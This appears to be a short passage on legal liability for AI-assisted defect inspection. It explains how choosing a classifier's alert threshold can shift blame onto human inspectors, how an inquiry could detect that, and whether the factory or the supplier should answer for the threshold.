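With the matched threshold, about 95 percent of the defective parts that reach customers had a green light, so the classifier missed them too. With the mismatched threshold, about 98 percent had a red light, so the inspector appears to have ignored a warning each time. The mismatched threshold lets more defective parts through but makes the classifier look almost blameless. Mock jurors sided with the patient more often when the AI had found what the radiologist missed, so a supplier or employer that fears lawsuits has a reason to choose the mismatched threshold.

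An inquiry can detect this by checking how many sound parts also had a red light. If the factory has to answer for the threshold, it can no longer use the red light to put the whole loss on the inspector, and it has a reason to look for a better threshold. It already has the records to find one and knows what each kind of mistake costs. Holding the factory responsible is fair only if it can change the threshold. If the supplier fixes the threshold and keeps the error rates secret, the factory can only choose whether to buy the classifier, and the supplier should answer for the threshold.
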